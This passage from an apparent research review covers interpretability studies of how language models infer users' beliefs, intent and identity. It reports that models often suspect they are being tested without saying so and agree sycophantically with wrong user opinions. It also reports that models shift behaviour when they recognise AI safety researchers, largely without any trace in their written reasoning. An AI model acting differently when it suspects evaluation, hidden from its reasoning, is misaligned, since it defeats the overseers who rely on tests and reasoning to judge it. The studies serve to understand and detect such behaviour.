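A system prompt stating the user's wish worked about as well, at 93%. A vaguer prompt to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate from 65% to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model treated the vaguer prompt as permission to help.

The 98% figure mostly describes how replies begin. In a test on 24 messages, the steered Qwen2.5-3B gave feedback in 3 replies when Kwon stopped them at 45 tokens and in 17 when they could run to 100. It congratulated the user first and then made suggestions. The effect lasted longer in Qwen2.5-7B, where it was equally strong after Kwon removed the first sentence of every reply.

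The learned direction beat the random-direction controls by less than the headline results suggest. Kwon steered each model towards criticism and towards recognition, counted the replies with feedback in each case, and subtracted the recognition count from the criticism count. The difference was 14 out of 24 for Qwen2.5-3B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. None of 48 random directions matched these, but the largest differences they produced were 13 and 15. Edits of this size can evidently change how much feedback a model offers for reasons unrelated to the user's purpose. Still, the differences from random directions were scattered around zero, so the learned direction would be unlikely to beat all of them on both models by chance.

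The most revealing test applied the same edit when users had asked for blunt criticism. The share of these users who received any criticism fell from 77% to 7% on one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% on the other, and from 68% to 42% on Llama. An edit that made the model believe the user wanted only recognition might well override an explicit request in this way, but an edit that merely suppressed feedback would do the same.

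Kwon argues against the second reading by showing that the steering direction is nearly perpendicular to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it (cosine similarity at most 0.13). But two perpendicular directions can have the same effect once later layers have processed them, as the film experiments showed for gender and age. Asking the steered model what the user was hoping to hear would be a more direct check. Without that check, the study shows that the purpose is readable and that behaviour can change, but not that the edit changed the model's estimate of the purpose.

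Results for other purposes were mixed. When users said they wanted to vent and not hear solutions, steering raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance from 70% to 98%, while Llama already complied 88% of the time without it. The models had to infer the most when the context only implied whether a user wanted support or practical help. Probes on the six models recovered this preference 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 57% from the words alone, but steering along the corresponding direction changed the two models Kwon tried no more than random edits did.

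### Goals in a negotiation

Two studies have tried to edit inferred goals in written negotiations, where the speakers are characters in a dialogue, not the model's users. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) starts from a failure similar to the birdhouse example. A model correctly answers that its negotiating partner wants firewood, but then offers water.

Their remedy was to train small additions to the model's early layers until a second, frozen copy could read each speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions from the activations. This changes the model's weights, so it isn't steering in the sense used here. Human judges rated how well Llama-3-8B's replies reflected the partner's state of mind, and the average rose from 0.17 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training every layer on the same task gave an average of only 0.31.

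It is doubtful that the training connected the model's behaviour to knowledge it already had. Before training, the speakers' desires could be read from Llama with 45% accuracy at best, and their intentions with 18%. The model may have made some of its bad offers because it lacked information about what the partner wanted, which training on the correct answers would have supplied.

Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind*, edited activations through a trained decoder of the kind that Pan and colleagues introduced. Changing the beliefs, desires or intentions that the decoder read from the activations produced better replies in 67% of comparisons for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 63% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Using activations from the middle of the larger model, the decoder identified both negotiators' priorities in 46% of dialogues,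 compared with 2% for a linear probe. This gap may exist because the priorities do not lie along simple directions, or because the decoder inferred some of them itself.

### What the user believes

A good answer also depends on what the user believes. Someone who thinks honey goes bad needs a different reply about storing it than someone who knows it keeps. In a small study, *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, Kamdar (2025) tested whether a compressed version of Qwen3-8B tracks a user's beliefs as a conversation moves on.

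The study used 121 claims, many of them common misconceptions, such as the idea that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. GPT-5-mini wrote conversations in which the user believes the claim, disbelieves it or is unsure. After the first message, the conversation moves to another topic for three to six turns, then returns to the claim with a neutral question. At that point, a linear probe identified the user's belief with 81.7% accuracy on claims it hadn't been trained on. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 57.9%, and guessing would score about 33%.

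The 57.9% probably understates how much the wording reveals. The same kind of classifier scored 86.4% when it had only the opening message, higher than the probe's score at the end of the conversation. The off-topic turns may have made the telling words harder for the classifier to detect, even though those words were still in the conversation. The probe still shows that the information is available to the model when it has to answer.

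Another experiment by Kamdar suggests that the model looks up the user's belief in the opening message when it needs it, rather than carrying that information through the conversation. *Attention* is the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. Kamdar blocked attention from the last token to the opening message and retrained the probes. Accuracy on the user's belief fell to between 38% and 40%, while a probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%.

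Kamdar tried steering the model by adding the difference between "believes it" and "disbelieves it" at the last token of the user's final message, but the answers didn't change reliably, even with very large edits. There are several possible reasons. The directions for different claims had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.15, so a direction averaged over all of them would contain little information about honey. If the model retrieves the belief from the opening message, it may be able to do so again after the edit. Kamdar also measured the tone and length of the answers, although the natural prediction is that steering would change how often the model corrects a misconception. Copying activations between conversations also failed, producing garbled text, possibly because of a bug that Kamdar hadn't found. These results aren't enough to conclude that the model ignores what its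 users believe.

In other cases, a user's belief affects the answer too much. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer correctly unless the user gives a wrong answer as their opinion. To find where the opinion takes effect, the researchers copied activations, one layer at a time, from the run without the opinion into the run with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion starts to reach the last token at around layer 12, but the model does not settle on an answer until layer 17.

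A few *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, carry the user's opinion to later tokens. Disabling them removed most of the agreement and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, more heads were involved. The heads do more than copy the letter of the user's answer. When the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it, eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten stayed the same, and some of the new ones worked against the model's original answer.

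This is unusually good evidence that information from the user controls the model's answer, because removing it restores the behaviour the model shows when the user doesn't provide it. It is less clear that the heads represent the *user's* belief, since they might carry any answer that the prompt recommends. Testing a message that attributes the same opinion to the user's brother, and says the user thinks he is wrong, would help distinguish these possibilities.

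### Present but unused?

Good faith and stated opinions can change what a model does. The wish for recognition has only a partial effect, and there is no evidence yet that a belief mentioned several turns ago has any. Training may account for some of this, since developers train chatbots to refuse people who seem to mean harm but don't have the same reason to train them to respond to a wish for recognition. The estimates also differ in how directly they bear on the model's next words. An opinion about which answer is correct practically supplies the answer, whereas the model must still work out how a belief about honey should affect its reply.

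A failed edit is weak evidence that a model doesn't use an estimate, because the edit may have missed the place where the model uses it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout predicted well how firmly an agent had settled on its next action (a rank correlation of 0.77), but steering towards a particular action produced it in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. The paper does not conclude from this that the representation has no causal role, because the experiments covered only some layers and directions and included no edit that was known to work on that model. Kamdar's study also lacked such an edit.

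As with the dashboard's probes, the direction that detects something may not be the one that controls it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that separates real from invented names with no ranking errors. Steering along it hardly reduced fabrication and could even increase it. Steering along a refusal direction did change the behaviour, though that direction was poor at detecting invented names.

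*CARD* (2026) reports a more informative failure, because steering worked for some questions but not others. It tested models that process both images and text on scenes whose characters may hold false beliefs. Steering improved the models' answers about what a character believed or knew, but never their answers about what the character intended to do, even though the models hadn't always chosen the same option for those questions before steering. If models represent their users in the same way, changing a model's answers to questions about its user wouldn't guarantee that it treats the user differently.

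Comparing a model's behaviour with what a probe can read from its activations avoids the problem of where to edit. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a linear classifier on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, while the model itself flagged 45.1% of the hazards in its answers. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first to get a gap of 53 points, but the two aren't comparable, because a model could rank every hazardous case above every harmless one, which gives a perfect AUC, and still miss many hazards if it flags few cases.

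A better comparison is with what the model would have done if it had acted on the estimate. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) does this for games. It compares the payoff the model actually got with the payoff from the best response to the belief a probe reads. The models got lower payoffs than that, and lower than the best response to the beliefs they had stated themselves would have given. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to have the model write down what it thinks the user wants, and then have people judge whether its reply provides it. If the model wrote that the user wanted congratulations and then suggested sanding the roof, it would have failed to use its estimate in the reply, wherever in the network the estimate was.

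## Evidence from frontier models

Most of the activation edits described so far used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can't edit Claude, GPT or Gemini this way because they don't have access to the models' activations. Evidence about how the largest models represent their users therefore comes mainly from developers, who do have access, and from outside researchers who change what the prompt says about the user.

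### Turning activations into words and back

Anthropic has studied Claude's activations with *natural language autoencoders*, which describe activations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one each for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Like the decoders in earlier sections, these autoencoders use a language model to interpret another model's activations, but they do so without being given a question.

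It has two parts, and both begin as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* gets a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes four or five short passages about that activation. The *reconstructor* reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation *h* and the reconstruction R(z) from the description *z*:

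loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The researchers report the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always output the average, whatever the description, would score 0. If its average squared error were 0.5 and the autoencoder's were 0.15, the autoencoder would score 0.7. The three Claude autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

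The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable, since a private code between the two parts would work just as well. To keep the descriptions in English, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the two parts probably don't rely on a hidden code.

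A verbalizer that works without questions has an advantage for studying user models. A decoder asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" may just give a plausible answer. If a verbalizer mentions Russian unprompted, no question can have suggested it.

### What the descriptions contained about users

The descriptions of Claude's activations included user traits that could be inferred from the conversation, such as gender and occupation. During training, the descriptions became more informative according to all five of the paper's tests, though sometimes only slightly. Opus 4.6's score on one test, a classification task, rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five, so these scores don't show that the autoencoder finds anything a reader of the conversation would miss.

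Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, a user who wrote entirely in English mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". According to the descriptions, the model persistently treated Russian as the user's real first language.

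The researchers checked five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

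This explains why the model switched languages, but it doesn't establish that the model represented its user incorrectly. Training on such pairs would teach a model to answer some English messages in Russian, and it would presumably represent Russian internally while preparing those answers, whatever it inferred about the user. The researchers counted every mention of a language, so their count doesn't distinguish an inference about the user from a plan for the reply.

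The descriptions also suggested that Claude often suspects it is being tested without saying so. This suspicion is close to an inference about the user's intent, because it concerns who the user is and what they want to find out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of it on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, and in under 1% of real conversations. These figures count a conversation if any one of 50 sampled descriptions suggests awareness of a test. That rule is fairly arbitrary, so the percentages are better for comparing settings than for estimating how often Claude suspects a test.

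For this inference, Anthropic did edit activations in a frontier model. It derived a steering vector from the difference between a prompt that says the model is being tested and a matched prompt that doesn't. Adding the vector at every layer of Opus 4.6 made the descriptions mention testing more often on all six evaluations, and subtracting it made them mention it less often. The descriptions therefore respond to changes made to the activations by an independent method. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would respond the same way to these manipulations.

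### How far to trust a description

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text, so a single mention of a user's occupation is weak evidence. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Denamganaï tested one publicly released autoencoder, using its own reconstructor to compare descriptions. The reconstructor matched each activation to its own description, rather than one from another conversation, in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the activation's own description with one claim falsified, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. That is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, based on 35 comparisons.

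A description with an error, such as "surgeon" instead of "nurse", could therefore still lead to a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in general themes than in details. They also put more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which were true more often. For example, if ten descriptions mention that the user works in a hospital, that claim deserves more weight than a single mention of the cardiology ward.

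Descriptions of a model's activations can still reveal information that is missing from the model's answers to direct questions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small open model Qwen3-8B for the age group of bloggers and the native language of people writing in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the writing itself.

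Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the writing alone, which leaves less room for descriptions to improve accuracy. Asking a frontier model may therefore be a better way to find out what it *can* infer about someone. However, asking is a worse way to find out what the model had inferred when it wrote an earlier reply, because the question prompts it to review the conversation and combine the cues.

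### Writing an edited description back

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, an experimenter can edit a description in plain English and convert the change into a steering vector:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The method adds the change at a chosen fraction α of the activation's length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.6 with a couplet that the model planned to end with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, changed related words such as "carrots", and steered with the difference at the end of the first line. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and used "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

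Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit might just have promoted that word. Another experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered at a single token of the prompt. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

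Neither edit concerned a user. The experiments show that an edited description can change what Opus 4.6 does, but they don't test whether it can change what the model assumes about the user. An experimenter could test this with the Russian conversation by changing only the claims about the user's first language, leaving any mention of the coming reply alone, and seeing whether the model answers in English. Asking the edited model where the user grew up would help show whether the edit had changed its estimate of the user or only its choice of language.

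Outsiders could run a similar test on smaller models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a public service that runs Anthropic's autoencoders for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Anthropic has also released the training code.

### The same questions from 280 people

Users of deployed systems often identify themselves without meaning to. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, puts a logged-in user's email address into the model's context. In *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether models respond differently depending on whose address they see. They changed the identity in the context but did not edit activations, so their results show how models respond to a name but not which internal representation is responsible.

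The study used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the US public. The context included each user's email address and a short memory file with their name and job or affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading task and Sonnet 5 did the other three. Each task had about 100 items. The table compares the well-known AI people with the general public.

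| Task | What the model had to do | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting its own behaviour | Choose an action in a dilemma, then say how confident it was that it would really act that way | −1.4 percentage points |
| Estimating its own ability | Give its chance of solving a very hard exam question | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grading | Score a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10 | −0.11 points on the scale |
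| Borderline requests | Respond to a request that might be harmful | Similar refusal rate |

The right answer to these questions doesn't depend on who is asking, and a hard exam question is just as hard when a famous researcher sends it. The average shifts are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude also reasoned more often before answering this group, by 4 percentage points when predicting its behaviour and 10 on borderline requests.

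The invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an employer's name has some effect and recognising the person adds to it. Fame alone doesn't explain the result, since the average shift for celebrities was only +0.24 points in a version of the behaviour task with reasoning switched off.

### A few names with large effects

The largest shifts came mostly from a few well-known AI safety researchers. Zhong and colleagues ranked all 280 identities by the average size of their shifts on five outcomes. Only 23 were well-known AI safety researchers, but they took all of the top five places and eight of the top ten. A random ranking would put about one of them in the top ten on average.

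Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, came first. Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points when she was the user, nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users. It also reasoned in 25 percentage points more of the trials. (These figures describe a model's reaction to a name, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment.)

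The results on borderline requests vary more. Claude's rate of suspicion was 7.3 points below average for Askell's requests, but this figure combines a fall of 11 points under her published address with one of 3.3 under an address the researchers made up. Ordinary users' rates have a standard deviation of about 3 points, mostly because of chance, so a fall of 3.3 points alone would be weak evidence of an effect. The rise of 14 points for Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising language models, is harder to attribute to chance.

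The study wasn't designed to measure how common such effects are. Its list of AI people was deliberately weighted towards safety researchers, and it used tasks that had shown an effect in a small pilot. Several more objective tasks in the pilot showed no effect, including one where the model judged whether another model had cheated. The main tasks also mostly measure what Claude reports about itself, and Claude may solve a problem just as often even when it gives itself a lower chance of solving it.

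Repeating most of the study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, gave similar average shifts, including a fall of 1.4 to 1.6 points in the model's confidence about its own behaviour. Safety-related identities again took eight of the top ten places, but they weren't the same ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky came first and Askell 45th. Angel Diaz, an invented person with an address at the safety organisation Redwood Research, came second, but ranked 37th with Claude. The tendency to react to safety researchers seems fairly general, but a result about one name may not carry over from one model to another.

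Zhong and colleagues also compared Askell with invented users on 24 models from OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini Flash, the Chinese GLM and DeepSeek series, and Claude Opus and Sonnet. Confidence was lower for Askell than for ordinary users in 22 models. Grades were lower in 21 models when the model graded a quoted exchange, and in 22 when the exchange appeared as the model's own earlier conversation. After correction for multiple comparisons, 16, 13 and 12 of these decreases, respectively, remained significant, and no model showed a significant increase. The effects were not consistently larger or smaller in newer models.

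### Effects without a mention

The newer models differed in how often their written reasoning mentioned who the user was. In the comparison across models, GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models tested did so in under 3%, though their answers still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception among recent models, at 63%.

In the main Claude experiment, the researchers checked 14,066 trials, chosen from the identities with the most extreme shifts. Claude reasoned about the user's identity in only 118 of them (0.84%) and mentioned a possible test in 213. Someone reading Claude's reasoning to detect this behaviour would almost always miss it. Some mentions may be missing from these counts because Anthropic provides only a summary of Sonnet's reasoning.

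With reasoning switched off, the confidence shift for famous AI people was still 80% to 83% as large, and the shift for Askell hardly changed. This is firmer evidence that most of the effect doesn't depend on any written thought about the user, reported or not.

Stating the user's expertise worked differently. When the context described an invented person at an AI company as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behaviour, confidence fell by 3.82 points on average, but by only 1.70 with reasoning off. Claude also discussed the situation more openly, and for some of these invented people it mentioned being evaluated in 48% of responses and the user's identity in 25%. A stated role seems to act largely through explicit reasoning, while the effect of a recognised name mostly doesn't depend on it. As with the demographic cues in smaller models, a test that states who the user is may therefore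 miss how a model treats someone it recognises, and so may safety tests full of invented names and companies.

### What an activation edit could add

Askell's name could lower Claude's confidence in at least three ways. Claude might represent the user as an expert on its behaviour and answer more carefully. It might infer that it is being tested. Or it might associate the name with writing about the limits of AI, which would make it more hesitant even if Askell weren't the user.

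Testing the last possibility doesn't require an activation edit. Researchers could mention Askell in the memory file as the user's colleague, much as the Rolls-Royce sentences distinguish a car's owner from the owner's friend. If confidence fell just as far, the name alone would be enough to cause the drop.

The other two explanations, suspicion of a test and Claude's representation of the user, are much harder to separate in a prompt, because whatever identifies the user as someone who studies Claude also makes a test more likely. An activation edit could change only one of them while keeping the name fixed. For example, Anthropic could leave Askell's address in the context and steer against awareness of testing, with vectors like those it has already used on Opus 4.6. If Claude's confidence returned to the level it reports for ordinary users, suspicion of a test would probably explain the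 shift. Claude's representation of the user would be the more likely explanation if its confidence stayed low.

The experiment would need a random-direction control. It would also need to apply the same edit to conversations with ordinary users, because steering against awareness of testing might raise Claude's confidence no matter who is asking.

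## Whether an edited activation is a changed belief

Suppose an edit changes a chatbot's estimate of its user from adult to child, and the chatbot then recommends picture books instead of programming textbooks. We would naturally say that the chatbot now believes it is talking to a child. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* connects this way of speaking to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we understand beliefs through their role in explaining and predicting behaviour. On this view, an edit has changed a belief if the model then behaves as we would predict from the new belief.

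That definition is reasonable, but one changed book list doesn't meet it. Somebody who learns that a caller is a child will use simpler words, stop recommending wine and perhaps ask whether a parent is around. They will change their mind if the caller then mentions a mortgage. An edit that changed a belief should affect a similarly wide range of behaviour, and the new belief should combine with other information and give way to contrary evidence. Researchers tested most of the edits described so far on only one or two behaviours, so other explanations remain possible.

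### Where an edit can act

In Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, the running example is the question "What color is a football?" The spelling suggests an American, so the answer is brown. Their causal model has two paths from the prompt to the answer:

prompt → meaning of the question → answer

prompt → inferred background of the user → answer

Implicit personalization is the second path. The ideal test for it would change only the user background that the model infers, but Jin and colleagues thought the interpretability methods of the time were not good enough to find and change that background inside a model. They instead used what they call *indirect intervention*. They took a question written as one kind of user would word it, had GPT-4 reword it as another kind of user would, and compared the answers over many such pairs. All seven models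 they tested gave significantly different answers to American and British wording.

The method depends on rewording prompts without changing their meaning, which doesn't always happen. One essay prompt in standard American English ends by telling the writer to use specific reasons, while the version in African American English only asks, "Why you say that?" If the second essay gives fewer reasons, the changed instruction could explain it. The model may also infer a different background from the one the experimenters intended, and Jin and colleagues point out that the test then underestimates the effect.

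An activation edit attempts the direct intervention that Jin and colleagues couldn't make. They don't analyse such edits, but their diagram shows how one can go wrong. The edit might change what the conversation is about, which belongs to the first path. It might act on the answer directly, or disturb the whole computation. Or it might reach the inferred background but push it to a value that no real prompt would produce.

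### Four rival explanations and their tests

The film experiments are an obvious case where an edit may carry a topic, since Yan and colleagues accept that their design can't separate a user's identity from the subjects the user mentions. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) shows how easily a topic can be mistaken for a fact about the user. Jumle recorded how a user's remark changed the activations of two Qwen3.5 models, stored the change, and added it back in a later conversation that didn't contain the remark. The stored change is the difference between the activations with the remark and those with some reference text, so it depends on which reference text is used.

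For the remark "I can't stand jazz music", one reference was the opposite remark, from a huge jazz fan. Subtracting it cancels the topic of jazz and leaves the attitude. On a scale from −1 to 1, shifts made this way moved recommendations away from what the user disliked by 0.23 in the smaller model and 0.25 in the larger one. The other two references were an average of similar remarks about other kinds of music, and no remark at all. Both leave jazz in the shift, and both moved recommendations *towards* what the user disliked (one edited model suggested Miles Davis), by 0.25 to 0.38.

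When users had stated a liking or a habit instead, all three references pushed in the same direction. Testing only those users would not have revealed that a shift reflected the thing mentioned rather than the user's attitude to it. Many studies of demographic cues have this limitation because their users take part in or enjoy whatever fits the stereotype. Studies could avoid it by comparing pairs like the Rolls-Royce owner and the owner's friend, or by including an upper-class user who hates yachts.

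An edit can also change the answer without changing anything the model infers. It might make the prose simpler or warmer, or make certain words more likely. To detect this, a test has to measure something that a change in style couldn't produce. The dashboard's main test is weak in this respect. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 had to match two answers, produced under opposite settings such as adolescent and older adult, to the two kinds of user. It would be right half the time by guessing, and a consistent difference in tone could be enough for it to be right every time.

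The yes-or-no hiring decisions in Fuentes and Mueller avoid that weakness, but the question is always whether to hire the candidate, so an edit that only favoured "Yes" would look like a more favourable assessment of every candidate. Edits can have this effect. When Jumle added stored facts to the larger model and asked yes-or-no questions about them, the model's preference for the right answer rose by 0.78 where that answer was "Yes" and fell by 0.73 where it was "No". Asking half the time whether to *reject* the candidate would expose such a bias.

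Fuentes and Mueller also built a second vector from résumés that did or didn't suit the job. Subtracting it cut Llama's hiring rate from 95.3% to 2.7%. But they had chosen the vector's layer and token position to favour "Yes" over "No" as strongly as possible, so one would expect it to have a large effect on that answer whatever it represents.

General disturbance is the easiest alternative explanation to test, because it requires only a random-direction control, but several studies omitted that control. It is also a fairly weak control, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses. Editing a direction that the model uses for something irrelevant is a stricter test, and the self-distillation study did this by editing gender when it tested refusals. Jumle did something similar by swapping in the shift from an unrelated remark.

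It is harder to tell whether an edit has pushed activations outside their natural range. The dashboard adds its direction at ten successive layers until the reply is complete, which may put the model in a state that no conversation would produce. Researchers usually check that the model still writes normal text, as Fuentes and Mueller did with *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is. But a fluent answer, such as the reply that there are no direct flights to Hawaii, can still come from a badly distorted state.

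A stronger test, suggested earlier for the self-distillation edits, compares steering with copying in an activation from a real conversation. Yan and colleagues copied activations to choose which layers to edit, but not to check the size of their edits.

The table shows what each edit changed and which of these tests the researchers ran. Kwon's study is the one about birdhouses and unwanted feedback.

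| Study | What the edit changed | Topic held fixed? | Outcome that style can't produce? | Random edit of equal size? | Check on natural range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Which user an answer seemed to suit | No | No | No | No |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Which group the model named | Yes, directions came from self-introductions | Partly, questions about the user | No | Text quality only |
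| Yan and colleagues | Recommended films | No | Yes, film titles | Yes | Partly, exact removal and a knowledge test |
| Fuentes and Mueller | Reading level and hiring | Partly, sentences named no profession | Partly, "Yes" always favourable | No | Text quality only |
| *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* | Answers about the user, and refusals | No | Yes, rotated options | Yes, plus an irrelevant attribute | Only that the model still chose an option |
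| Kwon | Amount of feedback | Yes, same object in both messages | No | Yes | No |
| Jumle | Recommendations and mentions of facts | Yes, with the opposite remark | Yes, balanced questions | Yes | Partly, coherence at each strength |

None of the studies of demographic attributes, expertise or intent ran all four tests in a strong form. There is good evidence that the self-distillation edits changed an estimate of the user, because they changed the model's answers to questions about the user much more than random edits did. But their directions come from conversations that also differ in topic. The directions used by Neplenbroek and colleagues avoid this problem, but they may partly work by making the model more likely to produce the name of a group.

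A change in a decoder's answer about the user doesn't establish that the model's belief changed. Some edits made through a decoder switched the decoder's answer but had much less effect on the model's behavior.

### Steering as a change in the odds

If an edit does change a belief, one would like to know how the new belief interacts with the evidence in the conversation. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an account based on Bayes' theorem. In odds form, the theorem says that the odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal its prior odds multiplied by how strongly the evidence favours it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Bigelow and colleagues propose that text supplies evidence and that steering shifts the prior:

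log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here *b* is the model's prior log odds without steering, *m* is the steering strength, and *N* is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants *a*, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. The exponent lets each further example add less than the one before.

They tested this on the model's own persona. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples of answers that a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who finds life meaningless might give, then asked whether a statement was something it would say. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general preference for one word can't explain the results. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, both for this model and for a version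 of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The formula could also predict how many examples the model would need to switch to the persona at a given steering strength.

Applying this to users is an extrapolation, but it gives a clear picture of what a changed belief would look like. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the text of a conversation makes it 9 to 1 that the user is an adult, a probability of 90%. An edit towards "child" divides the odds by 30:

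9 / 30 = 0.3, so the odds are 0.3 to 1 and the probability of an adult is 0.3 / 1.3 ≈ 23%

The model now favours "child". If the user then mentions a mortgage, which adults are 20 times as likely as children to do, the odds of an adult rise to 0.3 × 20 = 6 to 1, and the probability is back up to 86%. The same edit would have had little effect in a conversation where the odds were already 999 to 1, because dividing by 30 leaves 33.3 to 1, or 97%.

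If an edit works like a change in prior odds, it should flip uncertain estimates more easily than confident ones, and the model should still respond to evidence afterwards. If the edited model kept treating the user as a child even after the user talked about their mortgage and grandchildren, the edit would have overridden the model's inference instead of contributing to it. An experimenter could test this by varying the steering strength and the number of cues together, as Bigelow and colleagues did with examples of a persona.

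However, the good fit doesn't show that steering changes a *prior*. The formula adds the steering term to the evidence term, so a constant shift could equally represent another piece of evidence. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the shift as a change in the prior because it is the same for every input. But a late-layer bias towards whichever answer suits the persona would have the same form, since adding a constant to one answer's score multiplies its odds by a constant. The model would still have to recognise which answer suits the persona, so the bias would do more than promote a particular word, but it might not involve a belief.

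The account also fails when the edit is too strong. For the psychopath, the narcissist and a third, manipulative persona, the log odds followed the formula up to a steering strength of about 3 in either direction, and for the two nihilistic personas up to about 1.5. Beyond that, the answers drifted towards 50–50 even after a long run of examples, which shouldn't happen if the edit were still strengthening a belief. Measuring the log odds across the full range of strengths is therefore a useful check on any steering experiment. It shows the strength at which the edit stops working like a change in belief, but not whether the model would ever reach the states produced by weaker edits without steering.

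### What survives of a stored fact

People can use a belief as a premise. Someone who knows that your dog is called Pepper can tell you its name, put it in a birthday card and say no when asked whether the dog is called Max. Jumle stored 12 such facts about users, including names, jobs and home towns, and tested whether the models could use them as premises too.

The models could rarely use a fact that was present only as a stored shift. When the fact was in the conversation, 96% to 98% of replies used it correctly in tasks such as writing a message to the user's sister. With only the stored shift, at most 15% did, whatever the strength. Raising the strength made the models mention the fact more often, but usually by repeating a word in a loop. Asked for the dog's name, the larger model replied "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The stored shift also didn't help the models reason from the facts. Without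 any memory, they answered "No" to every yes-or-no question about the facts and so scored 50%. They scored 94% with the fact in the conversation, but the stored shift never raised the score above 50%.

Jumle's explanation is that a fact in a conversation affects each question differently. Attention goes back to where the user stated the fact and retrieves what is relevant to the current question. A stored shift is a fixed average of those effects, so it keeps only what is the same for every question. In a follow-up with two small models, Jumle copied activations between prompts that gave the dog different names. Copying at the word "Pepper" carried over all of the model's preference for that name, while copying at the word "dog" in the question carried over none of it.

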